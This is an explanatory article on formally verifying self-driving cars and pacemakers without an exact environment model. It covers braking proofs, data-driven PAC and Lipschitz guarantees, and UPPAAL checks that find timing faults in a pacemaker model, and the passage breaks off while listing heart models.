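# Verifying the safety of self-driving cars and pacemakers without an exact model of their environment

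## What a safety proof needs to know about the environment

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers use it routinely in the design of integrated circuits and have applied it with some success to operating-system kernels and cryptographic protocols. Self-driving cars and cardiac pacemakers are harder to verify because their safety also depends on their environment. A car can brake exactly as designed and still hit a vehicle that stops sooner than expected, and a pacemaker can run its program without error and still harm a patient whose heart responds in a way the designers did not foresee. A safety proof therefore needs a mathematical description of the environment as well as of the machine, but nobody has an exact description of road traffic or of a human heart. Researchers have tried assuming limits on what the environment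 can do, learning such limits from data, computing guarantees from samples, fitting a model and proving safety for it, and checking their assumptions while the machine is running.

### Two controllers and their surroundings

A self-driving car's controller is the software that processes data from the cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) and sets the steering and braking. Other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians choose their own movements, partly in response to what the car does.

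A pacemaker has a narrower job. Alur, Giacobbe and colleagues use it as their worked example in *Continuous-time Models for System Design and Analysis*. In a healthy heart, the sinoatrial node, a patch of tissue at the top of the right atrium, produces regular electrical pulses. Each pulse makes the two upper chambers (the atria) contract, slows down at the atrioventricular node while the lower chambers (the ventricles) fill, and then spreads quickly through the ventricles to make them pump. In a patient with bradycardia, the heart beats too slowly because the pulses fail to arise or travel. The pacemaker usually has two leads, one on the wall of the right atrium and one on the wall of the right ventricle, which sense electrical activity in nearby tissue. When an expected event does not occur in time, the pacemaker sends its own pulse.

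Pacemakers and self-driving cars both affect their environment and are affected by it. A pacemaker's pulse changes what the heart does next, and therefore what the pacemaker's leads sense. *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (Fan, Qi and Mitra, 2017) considers three cars in one lane, the first of which suddenly brakes. The second car must brake hard enough to avoid hitting the first, but gently enough that the third does not hit it from behind. Whether its braking is safe depends on the reaction time of the third car's driver.

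A controller and its environment respond to each other, forming a closed loop, and safety is a property of that loop. An environment model is a mathematical description of everything the controller interacts with but does not decide. For a self-driving car, this includes the grip of the car's own tyres. For pacemakers, *High-Confidence Medical Device Software Development* (Jiang and Mangharam, 2015) sets the goal of guaranteeing that the device never drives the patient into an unsafe condition, while acknowledging that physiologists do not completely understand the heart.

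### A proof for a braking car

A small case shows what such a proof looks like when the equations are known. A car brakes on a straight road towards a fixed obstacle at the 40-metre mark. Its state, meaning the numbers that determine what happens next, consists of its position x and its speed v. The unsafe set contains every state in which x is 40 metres or more. An ordinary differential equation (ODE) gives the rate of change of the state from its present value and inputs. If the brakes slow the car by 6 metres per second every second, the ODE until the car stands still is

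x′ = v,  v′ = −6.

Suppose the car starts braking between the 0- and 2-metre marks, at 18 to 20 metres per second (65 to 72 km/h). The reachable set contains every state the closed loop can reach from these starting states. The car is safe if the reachable set and the unsafe set don't overlap.

Simulation cannot settle this because there are infinitely many starting states, but algebra can. The quantity q = v² + 12x stays constant while the car brakes, because its rate of change is 2v·v′ + 12x′ = −12v + 12v = 0. Its starting value is at most 20² + 12·2 = 424. When the car stops, v is zero, so x equals q/12, which is at most 35.4 metres. The car never rolls backwards, so it is furthest along the road when it stops, and in every run it stays at least 4.6 metres short of the obstacle.

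With braking rate b and an obstacle at position m, the same argument gives the general condition v² ≤ 2b(m − x). Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, start from this condition in a textbook example of a car approaching a stop sign, and they let the controller accelerate as well as brake. If up to ε seconds can pass between one decision and the next, the controller has to leave room for what the car does in the meantime. It may accelerate at rate A only when

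2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv).

A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with b = 6, A = 2 and a decision every tenth of a second, must be at least 36.0 metres from the obstacle. Braking alone takes 33.3 metres.

Few systems have a conserved quantity as convenient as q. For most nonlinear ODEs, nobody can write down a formula for the solutions, so verification tools compute an over-approximation, which is a set that contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones. In the braking example, the rectangle of all states with x up to 35.4 metres and v up to 20 metres per second is an over-approximation. It includes a car at the 35-metre mark still doing 20 metres per second, which cannot happen, but it doesn't overlap the unsafe set, so it is enough to prove safety. A cruder estimate uses only the fact that braking lasts at most 3.4 seconds and the speed never exceeds 20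 metres per second, so the car certainly stays below the 70-metre mark. The resulting set overlaps the unsafe set, and a tool that relied on it would report a possible collision that cannot happen.

### From the model to the road

If rain reduces the braking rate from 6 to 4 metres per second squared, a car that starts at the 2-metre mark at 20 metres per second reaches the obstacle at 9.8 metres per second, about 35 km/h. The algebra is correct for a car that brakes at 6, but as Fulton and colleagues point out, a safety constraint is wrong if it is derived from equations that do not capture the real car.

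The designer can repair this by letting the braking rate take any value from 4 to 8. The new model covers wet and dry roads, but not ice. In this model the car may need to begin braking 50 metres before the obstacle, so the original claim about the 40-metre mark is no longer true and cannot be proved.

A safety proof about a model applies to the real system only if every behaviour of the real closed loop is also a behaviour of the modelled one. Then no real run can reach the unsafe set, since no modelled run does. A collision in the model does not show that the real system is unsafe, because that collision may never occur on a road. A model that allows more behaviours is therefore more likely to include all the real ones, but it is harder to prove safe. Whether a model includes every real behaviour is a factual question about roads or hearts, which mathematics alone cannot settle.

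*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017; first version July 2016) is an early statement of the difficulty of modelling the environment of systems built on AI. It describes a verifier as taking three inputs: a model of the system, a model of the environment and the property to prove. In the classic successes of formal verification, such as device drivers, the interface between system and environment is well defined, and a generous over-approximation of the environment does little harm. In rush-hour city traffic, however, it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, and a model that allows for everything yields so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless. For example, oncoming cars on a two-lane road pass within a couple of metres of each other. A model that permits every physically possible movement includes an oncoming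 car that swerves at the last instant, and no controller is safe against that.

### Drivers and scenes

If the obstacle is another car instead of a fixed object, m moves, and its motion depends on the driver. Her acceleration in the next second depends on where she wants to go, what she has noticed, and what she expects the automated car to do. The grip of her tyres limits that acceleration but does not determine it. Proofs about cars still need some account of it. Fulton and colleagues list three assumptions of existing proofs that do not hold in real autonomous systems. One is that the designer has a model of how every agent makes decisions. The model may leave choices open, but it has to be complete, or the result means little. Another is that the equations of motion are accurate enough to predict how each action changes positions and speeds.

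Their remaining assumption is that the controller knows the state of the world in symbols, such as the position of every relevant obstacle to within some error. The stop-sign proof takes m as given, but a real car has to infer it from camera images. A complete environment model would therefore also have to describe how every scene the car may meet turns into sensor readings.

Nobody can list all of those scenes. The self-driving company Waymo (2026) reports nearly 200 million miles of fully autonomous driving, but it still simulates rare scenes because its fleet can hardly record them. Its Waymo World Model, a generative AI model that produces camera and lidar data, has simulated a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, an elephant, and a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume. Such a tool lets engineers test more scenes, but it does not supply the complete set that a proof would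 have to cover.

### Why the heart's equations are not enough

The voltage across a heart cell's membrane changes as ions such as sodium and potassium flow in and out, and physiologists have described these flows with nonlinear ODEs for decades. In principle, one could couple enough of these cell models together, add a model of the pacemaker, and attempt a safety proof. The obstacles are the parameters, the differences between patients, and the amount of computation required.

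To fit a model to a single heart cell, Yang, Jeng and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale synthetic data enable digital twins of human excitable cells*, had to infer 52 parameters that govern six electrical currents. They trained a neural network on up to 1.1 million simulated cells. From one recording per cell, the network produced models that closely matched the measured voltage of two live cells grown from stem cells. The parameters may still be wrong, because different combinations can produce the same voltage curve. *Modelling variability in cardiac electrophysiology* calls the parameters of such models unidentifiable in practice for this reason. This matters for a proof because two parameter sets that produce the same voltage on every recorded beat may predict different responses to a pacing pulse at an untested moment. Real cells also vary from beat to beat, as *Uncertainty and variability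 in models of the cardiac action potential* notes, whereas the models generally have fixed parameters and produce a single prediction.

Patients also differ from one another. Jiang and Mangharam write that the variability between humans is orders of magnitude greater than that between two cars off the same assembly line. Two patients may need models with different equations, as well as different numbers in them. *Learning Cardiac Electrophysiology Digital Twins Through Agentic Discovery of Hybrid Structure* (2026) starts from the observation that a model tuned to one patient can easily fail on another because of its structural assumptions. According to *AI in the EP lab*, doctors also cannot directly measure many of the electrical properties that govern conduction without an invasive procedure.

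Disease also changes the equations. *Advances and challenges in personalized cardiac modeling and simulation* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews how modellers fill the gaps for patients who have had a heart attack. The most widely cited scheme for the damaged tissue around a scar uses figures from dogs, reducing the sodium current by 62%, the calcium current by 69% and two potassium currents by 70% and 80%. The conductivity of the tissue is a population average, and the anatomy comes from scans with about 10 millimetres between slices. In one study of the atria that the review describes, three ways of representing scar tissue in the same patient's images gave markedly different patterns of circulating electrical waves. These models are meant for predicting dangerous rhythms rather than for pacemaker proofs, but they are about as detailed as models of an individual heart get.

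Detailed heart models also take a lot of computing time. *A physics-informed eikonal model for simulating arrhythmias in the human heart* (Schrotter, Gsell and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of five seconds of an abnormally fast rhythm, using a detailed whole-heart model that takes its figures for damaged tissue from the same dog-derived scheme. The run took about 17 hours on 192 processor cores, and each run covers only one starting state and one choice of parameters. Trying just two values for each of ten uncertain parameters would take 1,024 runs, or roughly two years on the same machine, and would prove nothing about the values in between.

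Schrotter and colleagues also built a much faster approximate model, which completed the same five seconds in about four minutes on 32 cores and closely matched the detailed one. Faster runs help with fitting and testing, but in some rhythms small differences still grow. In simulations of waves that rotate within healthy tissue, minor changes to parameters or even to solver settings make two runs of the detailed model diverge. An over-approximation has to contain all of these diverging runs, so it can soon become too large to exclude anything.

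### Three degrees of ignorance

What can still be proved depends on what is available in place of exact equations.

Sometimes engineers have a black-box simulator, a program or device they can run and observe but whose equations they do not have. Fan and colleagues treated a ready-made vehicle model from the software company MathWorks as a black box. They chose speeds and positions, ran the model and recorded the trajectories. Waymo's generative model is a far larger example. With a simulator, engineers can pick the starting state, repeat a run and change one thing at a time. But a proof about the simulator applies to the road only as far as the simulator includes what happens there.

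In other cases the analyst has only recordings, such as logs of human driving or traces of a patient's heartbeat, and cannot choose the conditions they were made under. If a driver in the log slowed down to let a car merge, the log doesn't show what she would have done if the other car had hesitated. Recordings also lack most rare events, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

In the least informative case, designers know only the kinds of events that can occur. A pacemaker's software works from the times at which its leads report activity in the atrium or the ventricle, so it does not need the voltage of every cell. A designer who distrusts every available heart model can still write one in which these events come at almost any moment within broad limits. The usual formalism is the timed automaton, a finite-state machine with clocks. Alur and colleagues begin with a more detailed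 model, a hybrid automaton, which is a finite-state machine whose states each have their own continuous dynamics. They give each heart cell four phases with simple linear ordinary differential equations. They then replace this model with a timed automaton, which discards much of this detail but which existing tools handle much better. To carry conclusions back to the more detailed model, one has to prove that the timed automaton is an abstraction of it.

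### How researchers frame the problem now

Seshia and colleagues proposed two responses to a missing environment model. The first is for designers to work out which assumptions about the environment are sufficient for safety, preferably the weakest ones that the system can monitor while it runs. The group had extracted such assumptions only in simple cases. The second is to actively gather data from real and simulated environments and keep updating the models with it.

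Data-driven methods have since become the main approach. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, a July 2026 survey by Samari, Abate and colleagues, refers to a few hundred articles on verifying systems, or designing controllers for them, without an explicit model. According to the survey, accurate models are often unavailable, and existing models tend to be either simplified and so incomplete, or too complex to use. Heart models of both kinds exist. The survey separates indirect methods, which fit a model to data and then verify the model, from direct methods, which derive a guarantee from the data without first identifying a model. The weak point of indirect methods is the mismatch between the fitted model and the true system, which remains hard to quantify, especially for nonlinear systems. Direct methods avoid the fitting step, but a finite set of observations never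 contains every behaviour, so they need a further assumption to extend the guarantee to unobserved cases.

Many of the direct methods also need a large number of separate runs, either independent of one another or started from states the analyst chooses. Samari and colleagues therefore consider these methods suited mainly to simulators. An analyst cannot run such experiments in live traffic or on a patient's heart.

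## What a finite amount of data can and cannot prove

One recorded collision proves that a system is unsafe, but safe runs alone cannot prove that it is safe, however many are recorded. This is true even when the measurements are perfect and the system always does the same thing from the same state.

### Two systems that fit the same data

Suppose a system moves in steps from state x to state f(x), and an analyst can run it only as a black box. If she records N transitions and none ends in the unsafe set, she still cannot conclude that the system is safe.

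1. There are infinitely many permitted starting states and only N observations, so there is some starting state z that she has not tested.
2. Let g be a second system that behaves exactly like f everywhere except at z, from which it goes straight into the unsafe set.
3. Testing g at the same N states would have produced the same N transitions.
4. Any method that works from the data alone therefore gives the same verdict on f and g. If the verdict is "safe", it is wrong about g.

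A method that never wrongly declares a system safe can therefore never declare any system safe. Running more tests only changes where z is. Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help either, because those results are also identical for f and g.

Real machines rarely misbehave at one isolated point, but a fault over a narrow range can also escape a finite set of tests. The car from the earlier proof brakes at 6 metres per second squared towards an obstacle at the 40-metre mark. Suppose engineers test it from the 0-metre mark at starting speeds from 18 to 20 metres per second, in steps of 0.1. A software fault that halves the braking rate for starting speeds between 19.32 and 19.38 would affect none of their 21 tests, yet a car starting at 19.35 would need 62 metres to stop. The engineers need to know how steeply stopping distance can change with speed. Knowing only that it changes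 smoothly would not help, because a smooth curve can rise and fall again within any gap between tested speeds.

A guarantee therefore requires an added assumption. Samari and colleagues sort the assumptions in the literature into three kinds: the samples come independently from a fixed distribution, the analyst knows a Lipschitz constant, or the analyst knows something about the system's structure, such as that it is linear.

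### Independent samples

If the analyst picks her test states at random, the rival system g still fits her data, but it goes wrong so rarely that she may be willing to ignore it. A system that often went wrong would probably have failed a test. If a fraction p of all cases is unsafe, the probability that N independent tests all come out safe is (1 − p)^N. For p = 1% and N = 459, this is just under 1%. So if all 459 tests come out safe, she can state with 99% confidence that at most 1% of cases are unsafe.

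This is a PAC guarantee, short for "probably approximately correct". A slightly more generous rule, which *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) borrows from learning theory, is

N ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/δ),

where ε is the tolerated fraction of unsafe cases and 1 − δ is the confidence. With both at 1%, it asks for 461 tests. Confidence is cheap: shrinking δ from 1% to one in ten billion raises the number to 2,303. Shrinking ε from 1% to 0.01% raises it to 46,052, and no finite number of tests brings ε to zero. The number of state variables makes no difference, though in scenario optimisation, where the samples also serve to fit a safety certificate, the count grows with the number of coefficients to fit.

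Written out, the guarantee has one probability inside another:

P( P(a future case is unsafe) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The outer probability is over the data. If many analysts repeated the procedure with fresh samples, at most a fraction δ of them would draw a false conclusion. The inner probability is over future cases, with the data fixed.

The meaning of a 1% bound depends on what counts as a case. A heart beats about 100,000 times a day, so if a case is one heartbeat, the bound allows up to 1,000 unsafe beats a day. If a case is one patient, it allows one patient in a hundred to be at risk. The cases must also be independent, so 459 successive moments of one drive don't qualify. The rule works for any distribution, but only if future cases come from the same distribution as the samples.

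Even when all this holds, the tolerated 1% can be the cases that matter most, such as every case in which a child runs into the road. Samari and colleagues therefore consider PAC guarantees unsuitable for some safety-critical uses. Stronger guarantees need more prior knowledge. For black-box systems with random disturbances, Wu, Wagner and colleagues call them "generally infeasible" unless constants such as a Lipschitz constant are known (*PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, 2025).

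### A known Lipschitz constant

Let m(x) be the safety margin from starting state x, for example the distance by which the car stops short of the obstacle. A negative margin means a collision, and zero still counts as safe. The number L is a Lipschitz constant for m if

|m(x) − m(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

for every pair of states x and y, where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them. A test at x with margin m(x) then shows that every state within a distance of m(x)/L is safe too.

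An analyst can sometimes derive such a constant from physics. If the braking rate b is the same for every starting speed and is at least 4 metres per second squared, then for starting speeds v up to 20 metres per second, the stopping distance v²/2b changes by at most 5 metres for each metre per second of starting speed. A test in which the car stops 5 metres short then shows that it would also stop in time from any starting speed within 1 metre per second of the tested one. The software fault described above would break this limit, because it doubles the stopping distance when the starting speed changes by a few hundredths of a metre per second. An analyst who relies on the constant therefore assumes there is no such fault.

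With several tests, the lowest margin at x consistent with all of them is the largest of the values m(xᵢ) − L·‖x − xᵢ‖. Huang (2023), in *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning*, recounts a theorem of Milanese and Novara that bounds of this form are the tightest possible. If the bound is negative at some untested state, then another system exists that matches all the data, satisfies the same Lipschitz constant L and is unsafe at that state. To prove safety, the tests must therefore be close enough together that the bound is not negative at any state.

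The number of tests needed depends on the number of state variables. Suppose each variable runs from 0 to 1, L is 1, and every test shows a margin of 0.05. If distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate, each test covers a cube with sides of 0.1. One dimension takes ten tests, at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Two dimensions take 100 tests, and six take a million. No arrangement of fewer tests can cover six dimensions, because each cube fills only a millionth of the volume.

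A system of only three cars in one lane has six dimensions, a position and a speed for each car. At one test per second, a million tests take 12 days. If the constant is 2 instead of 1, the number rises to 64 million, which takes two years. Samari and colleagues use ordinary straight-line distance, which requires even more tests. With a constant of 1, a square grid needs 25 points along each side, or 244 million in all.

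Wider margins greatly reduce the number of tests needed. A single test at the centre with a margin of 0.5 covers the whole cube in any number of dimensions. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz studied the related problem of certifying that a point is close to the maximum of a Lipschitz function. They showed that the smallest possible number of evaluations depends on how far the function lies below its maximum at each point, so regions far below it need few. For safety testing, this suggests concentrating on states with thin margins, which are common in traffic.

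Some systems have no finite Lipschitz constant. For example, a millisecond's difference in the timing of a heartbeat can determine whether a pacemaker sends a pulse.

### Two meanings of 99%

For a system without randomness, a complete grid of tests and a valid constant give a guarantee that doesn't involve probability. If the analyst draws her test states at random instead, they may leave a gap, so the guarantee holds only at some confidence level. In the six-dimensional example, she can divide the cube into 64 million cells with sides of 0.05. About 1.4 billion uniform random draws then put at least one test in every cell with 99% confidence. If all the tests show a margin of at least 0.05, she can be 99% confident that the system is always safe.

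If 461 random draws all turned out safe, an engineer without a Lipschitz constant could be 99% confident that the system is safe in at least 99% of cases. On a million trips a day, that allows up to 10,000 unsafe trips, while a guarantee that the system is always safe allows none, if it is true. If the engineer has 99% confidence in that stronger guarantee, the remaining 1% is the risk that the draws missed a dangerous region, which would make the guarantee wrong for every car that depends on it.

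A 99% confidence level limits how often the procedure passes an unsafe system. It doesn't mean that a certified system has a 99% chance of being safe. If a company put 1,000 designs through the procedure and all of them were unsafe, about ten might pass, and every certified design would be unsafe.

### Estimating the constant from the same data

Engineers often don't know the Lipschitz constant in advance. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes the constant as "critical prior knowledge" and then estimates it from a stored dataset. The simplest estimate is the steepest slope between any two samples. With exact measurements, this estimate never exceeds the true constant. It is too low whenever the function is steeper somewhere between the samples, which can make an unsafe system appear safe.

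The reasoning is also circular. Systems f and g produced the same data, so they get the same estimate, and a method that uses it to certify f will also certify g. To know that the estimate is high enough, the analyst would already have to know that nothing steeper lies between her samples, but the constant was needed to establish that. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, concludes that nobody can estimate an upper bound on the constant without sampling every point, so data can only support a lower bound. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) reports the same flaw in a standard estimation rule, whose estimates approach the true constant as data accumulate but never bound it from above with any finite amount of data.

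*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) calls a known constant a reasonable assumption because many methods exist for estimating it, and adds that the constant need not be tight. An engineer can therefore multiply an estimate by two or ten to be careful, but the data do not show which factor is enough, and in six dimensions doubling the constant multiplies the number of tests by 64.

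In *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020), Knuth, Chou and colleagues use a more careful statistical method. They draw batches of random pairs of points, take the steepest slope in each batch, and fit a distribution with an upper limit to these values. If the fit passes a statistical test, they use the fitted limit plus an allowance for error as their estimate of the constant. This estimate exceeds the true constant with a probability the user chooses, but they note that this holds only in the limit of infinitely large batches. A steep region too narrow for any of the pairs to hit would affect neither the fit nor the test.

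Huang instead assumes a limit K on the function's second derivatives, which restricts how quickly the slope can change. Samples are then enough to estimate the constant to within an error e, but the number required grows at least as fast as (K/e)^d in d dimensions, and K must also be known beforehand. He adds that control methods often ignore the estimation error, which he calls problematic when the goal is a worst-case guarantee.

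The same dispute exists over the RKHS norm, another measure of smoothness. The error bounds of many machine-learning methods for control depend on it. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, write that finite data generally yield only an underestimate of the norm, and that the rules of thumb in use "invalidate all safety guarantees". They instead assume some extra smoothness and extrapolate from how the estimate levels off as samples accumulate. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) proposed relying on a Lipschitz constant, but *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objected that this constant is also unknown and about as hard to estimate. These methods may well give accurate estimates for the functions engineers usually meet. A certificate that uses such an estimate still depends on the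 estimate being high enough, and should include that condition.

### Known structure

Knowing a system's structure can replace many tests. Suppose a car's next speed is a·v + b·u, where v is its present speed, u is the pressure on the brake pedal, and a and b are unknown. With the pedal released, the car slows from 10 to 9.9 metres per second in one step, so a is 0.99. With u = 1, it slows from 10 to 9.3, so b is −0.6. These two observations are enough to calculate the next speed in every case, including from speeds nobody has tested. For example, from 30 metres per second with u = 5, the next speed is 26.7.

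In general, a linear system with n state variables and m inputs needs only n + m exact observations, if they are varied enough. If the three cars in one lane followed linear equations with one input, seven observations would be enough. They can all come from a single recorded run, which makes this approach far more practical outside a simulator. But a log in which the driver never touches the brake would contain no information about b, and noisy measurements require a known limit on the noise. The larger risk is that the system is not linear. If the tyres start to slip at u = 4, the prediction for u = 5 is wrong, and there is no sign of the error in either observation.

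Monotonicity is a weaker assumption. In a monotone system, trajectories that start in a certain order stay in that order. If a car that starts faster and further along the road always stops further along, one test of the worst case is enough. If a car that starts at the 2-metre mark at 20 metres per second stops safely at 35.3 metres, every car that starts no faster and no further along is safe too. The software fault would break this assumption as well, since a car starting at 19.35 metres per second would stop further along than one starting at 20.

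Samari and colleagues mention that monotone systems occur in places such as transport networks and biological systems, but the heart's response to the timing of a pulse is not monotone. A pulse immediately after a beat has no effect, a slightly later one can set off a dangerous rhythm, and an even later one produces an ordinary beat.

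## A pacemaker proved safe against almost any heart rhythm

Because a pacemaker's software uses only the times of atrial and ventricular events, a verifier can leave out equations for the heart and let these events occur at any time. If the pacemaker stays within its limits for every possible sequence of events, it also does so for those that real hearts produce.

Jiang, Pajic and colleagues (2012) gave such a proof in *Modeling and Verification of a Dual Chamber Implantable Pacemaker*. They built their pacemaker model from a specification and a technical guide by the manufacturer Boston Scientific. The specification came out in 2007 with a public challenge to apply formal methods to it, according to *Show, Don't Tell* (2024), a paper on learning pacemaker logic from expert demonstrations.

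### Five timers

The model has five components, each of them a small timed automaton. Jiang and colleagues gave the timers typical clinical values.

| Timer | Value (ms) | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Lower rate interval | 1,000 | Sets the longest time between ventricular events. If 850 ms pass after a ventricular event without an atrial one, the pacemaker paces the atrium. |
| Atrioventricular interval | 150 | If no ventricular beat follows an atrial event within this time, the pacemaker paces the ventricle. |
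| Upper rate interval | 400 | Holds back a ventricular pace until this much time has passed since the last ventricular event. |
| Atrial refractory period | 100, with 50 of blanking | Stops atrial signals that come just after a ventricular event from triggering a pace. During blanking, the pacemaker does not register them at all. |
| Ventricular refractory period | 150 | Filters out ventricular signals that come just after a ventricular event. |

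The ventricular refractory period is the simplest component. Its automaton waits in an idle state until the ventricular lead registers activity. It then sends a "ventricular beat" message to the other components, sets its clock to zero and moves to a second state, where it ignores further signals. After 150 milliseconds it returns to the idle state.

Together, the timers keep the ventricles from beating too slowly. If the pacemaker senses an atrial event less than 850 milliseconds after the last ventricular event, the atrioventricular timer runs out before 1,000 milliseconds have passed, and the pacemaker then paces the ventricle unless it has already beaten. If the pacemaker senses no atrial event by 850 milliseconds, it paces the atrium then and, if necessary, the ventricle at 1,000.

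### A heart that can beat at any moment

The environment model, which Jiang and colleagues call the random heart model, is even simpler than the pacemaker. It consists of two identical automata, one for the atrium and one for the ventricle. After each beat or pace, the automaton waits between a minimum and a maximum time, then produces another beat. The beat can come at any point in that interval, and the model assigns no probabilities to when it comes. With a minimum of zero and a maximum of infinity, the model covers every possible input to the pacemaker, including a heart that races, stops or changes its rhythm from one beat to the next.

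They then used UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata. A model checker is a program that searches all the reachable states of a model for one that violates a requirement. Because clocks can take infinitely many values, UPPAAL works with whole ranges of values at once. Alur and colleagues point out that an algorithm can always determine whether a timed automaton can reach a given state, which is not true of hybrid automata in general.

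UPPAAL proved two properties. Let t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on be the times, in milliseconds, of successive ventricular events, whether natural beats or paces. Then

- tₖ₊₁ − tₖ ≤ 1000 for every k, so the ventricles never go more than a second without an event;
- tₖ₊₁ − tₖ ≥ 400 whenever the later event is a pace, so the pacemaker never paces the ventricles faster than 150 times a minute.

The second property restricts only the pacemaker, because a heart can beat too fast on its own and the device cannot slow it down. Both properties hold without exception, and proving them requires no data about hearts, no Lipschitz constant and no confidence level. The proofs do rely on the device's software behaving like the model and on the events it registers corresponding to real heartbeats.

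A heart model with so few constraints is also quick to check. Alur and colleagues rebuilt the model and verified each property in a hundredth of a second. When they replaced the random heart with a more realistic one made of atrial and ventricular parts, the model had too many states for UPPAAL to finish. Even checking that a signal travels along a chain of heart cells took 0.2 seconds for four cells, 6.8 seconds for five and 28 minutes for six. The random heart avoids this growth because it has almost no internal state to track.

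### How a new feature broke the lower limit

Real pacemakers have more than five timers. One common addition deals with supraventricular tachycardia, an abnormally fast rhythm in the atria. The atrioventricular node normally protects the ventricles by letting only some atrial beats through, for example one in three. A dual-chamber pacemaker can bypass this protection because it paces the ventricle after each atrial event that gets past its filters.

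Manufacturers therefore include a mode-switch algorithm. It keeps a count that goes up by one for each atrial interval shorter than 350 milliseconds and down by one for each longer interval. When the count reaches eight, the algorithm waits for eight ventricular events. If the count is still positive, it then switches the pacemaker to a fallback mode. In this mode the pacemaker paces only the ventricle and times each pace from the last ventricular event. When the count falls to zero, the pacemaker returns to its normal mode.

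Jiang and colleagues added this algorithm to their model and repeated both checks. The upper limit still held, but UPPAAL found a run that violated the lower one. The cause is a switch between two timers. In fallback mode, the lower rate timer paces the ventricle 1,000 milliseconds after the last ventricular event. In normal mode, the atrioventricular timer paces it 150 milliseconds after an atrial event.

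Suppose an atrial event comes 990 milliseconds after the last ventricular event and brings the count to zero. The pacemaker would have paced the ventricle 10 milliseconds later, but instead it changes mode, waits 150 milliseconds and paces at 1,140. Pacing is late whenever the atrial event that triggers the switch comes between 850 and 1,000 milliseconds after the last ventricular event. The later it comes, the longer the delay, up to 150 milliseconds. An atrial event before 850 milliseconds doesn't make pacing late, because the 150-millisecond wait ends before the one-second limit.

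The longest gap is thus about 1,150 milliseconds, or 52 beats a minute instead of 60. One such gap would hardly endanger a patient. Alur and colleagues reproduced the failure, and they describe even one pulse every 1.5 seconds as reasonable. Still, the pacemaker violated the requirement, even though the original timers satisfied it and the new algorithm was meant only to prevent fast pacing. Engineers who add a feature to a verified device therefore have to verify the whole device again. Alur and colleagues needed about two and a half minutes to check the lower limit for the larger model.

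The algorithm also failed at its own task. Jiang and colleagues set the model's ventricles to beat every 500 to 800 milliseconds on their own and its atria to beat every 100 to 200 milliseconds. With atria this fast, the pacemaker should always switch to fallback mode eventually, but UPPAAL found a run in which it never does. The reason is the 50-millisecond blanking period, which can hide every other atrial beat:

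1. The atria beat every 200 milliseconds, and one of these beats comes 10 milliseconds after a ventricular pace. The pacemaker does not register it.
2. The next atrial beat comes 210 milliseconds after the pace. The pacemaker registers it and starts the atrioventricular timer, which runs out at 360 milliseconds.
3. The upper rate timer holds the ventricular pace back until 400 milliseconds.
4. The following atrial beat comes at 410 milliseconds, again 10 milliseconds after a pace, and the cycle repeats.

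The pacemaker registers atrial beats 400 milliseconds apart, which it classifies as slow. It keeps pacing the ventricles 150 times a minute indefinitely, even though the heart's own ventricular rate was normal.

Neither failure shows that a pacemaker on the market has the same fault. Jiang, Pajic and colleagues (2014) note in *Closed-loop Verification of Medical Devices with Model Abstraction and Refinement* that they lacked the details of the manufacturer's software needed for a more faithful model. One way to check is to reproduce the suspicious sequence on a real device. The group had built an electronic heart that can interact with a commercial pacemaker for such tests.

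### Rhythms that no patient has

The random heart can produce ventricular beats a millisecond apart, although real tissue needs time to recover after each beat. Its atrium and ventricle are also unconnected, so a beat in one never causes a beat in the other. These unrealistic behaviors don't affect the two properties already proved, which hold for impossible rhythms as well as possible ones, but they do cause problems for stronger requirements.

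For example, a designer might want to prove that the ventricles of a patient with a pacemaker never beat more than 150 times a minute. This fails in the model because the random heart can race on its own. The designer really wants to rule out pacemaker-mediated tachycardia, in which the pacemaker speeds up a heart whose rate would otherwise be normal. To state that requirement, the designer has to separate beats that the pacemaker caused from beats that the heart produced by itself, but in the random heart nothing causes a beat.

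The runaway pacing in the mode-switch example is one form of pacemaker-mediated tachycardia. Another is endless-loop tachycardia, which can begin with a single early beat in the ventricle. The electrical signal travels backwards through the heart's conduction pathway and activates the atrium. The pacemaker cannot distinguish this from a normal atrial beat, so it paces the ventricle, and the pace sends another signal backwards. If the signal takes 200 milliseconds to reach the atrium, the atrioventricular timer runs out 350 milliseconds after the previous pace, and the upper rate timer delays the next pace until 400. The heart then stays at 150 beats a minute, even though the pacemaker follows its specification at every step. A test that plays recorded heart signals to the device cannot reveal the loop, because the recording does not respond to the paces. Jiang and Mangharam write that developers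 had missed both forms in their hazard analysis and that studies identified them only after the devices had reached patients.

Jiang and colleagues first looked for the endless loop by narrowing the random heart. They required its own atrial and ventricular beats to be more than 400 milliseconds apart, so that any faster rhythm would have to come from the pacemaker. They checked this model with UPPAAL and found that it had no endless loop. The result did not hold for real hearts, because the narrowed model had no backward conduction and so could not produce a rhythm that cardiologists already knew. If they had not known about this rhythm, they could have taken the result as a proof of safety. The loop appeared once they added a component that carries signals between the atrium and the ventricle in both directions. Any narrowing of the random heart risks excluding something that a real heart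 does.

### From a free heart to a detailed one

In their 2014 paper, Jiang and colleagues replaced these improvised changes with a series of heart models:

- H0 gives every piece of heart tissue its own timed automaton, with phases for rest, conduction and recovery. It is too large to use, and nobody could measure all its parameters.
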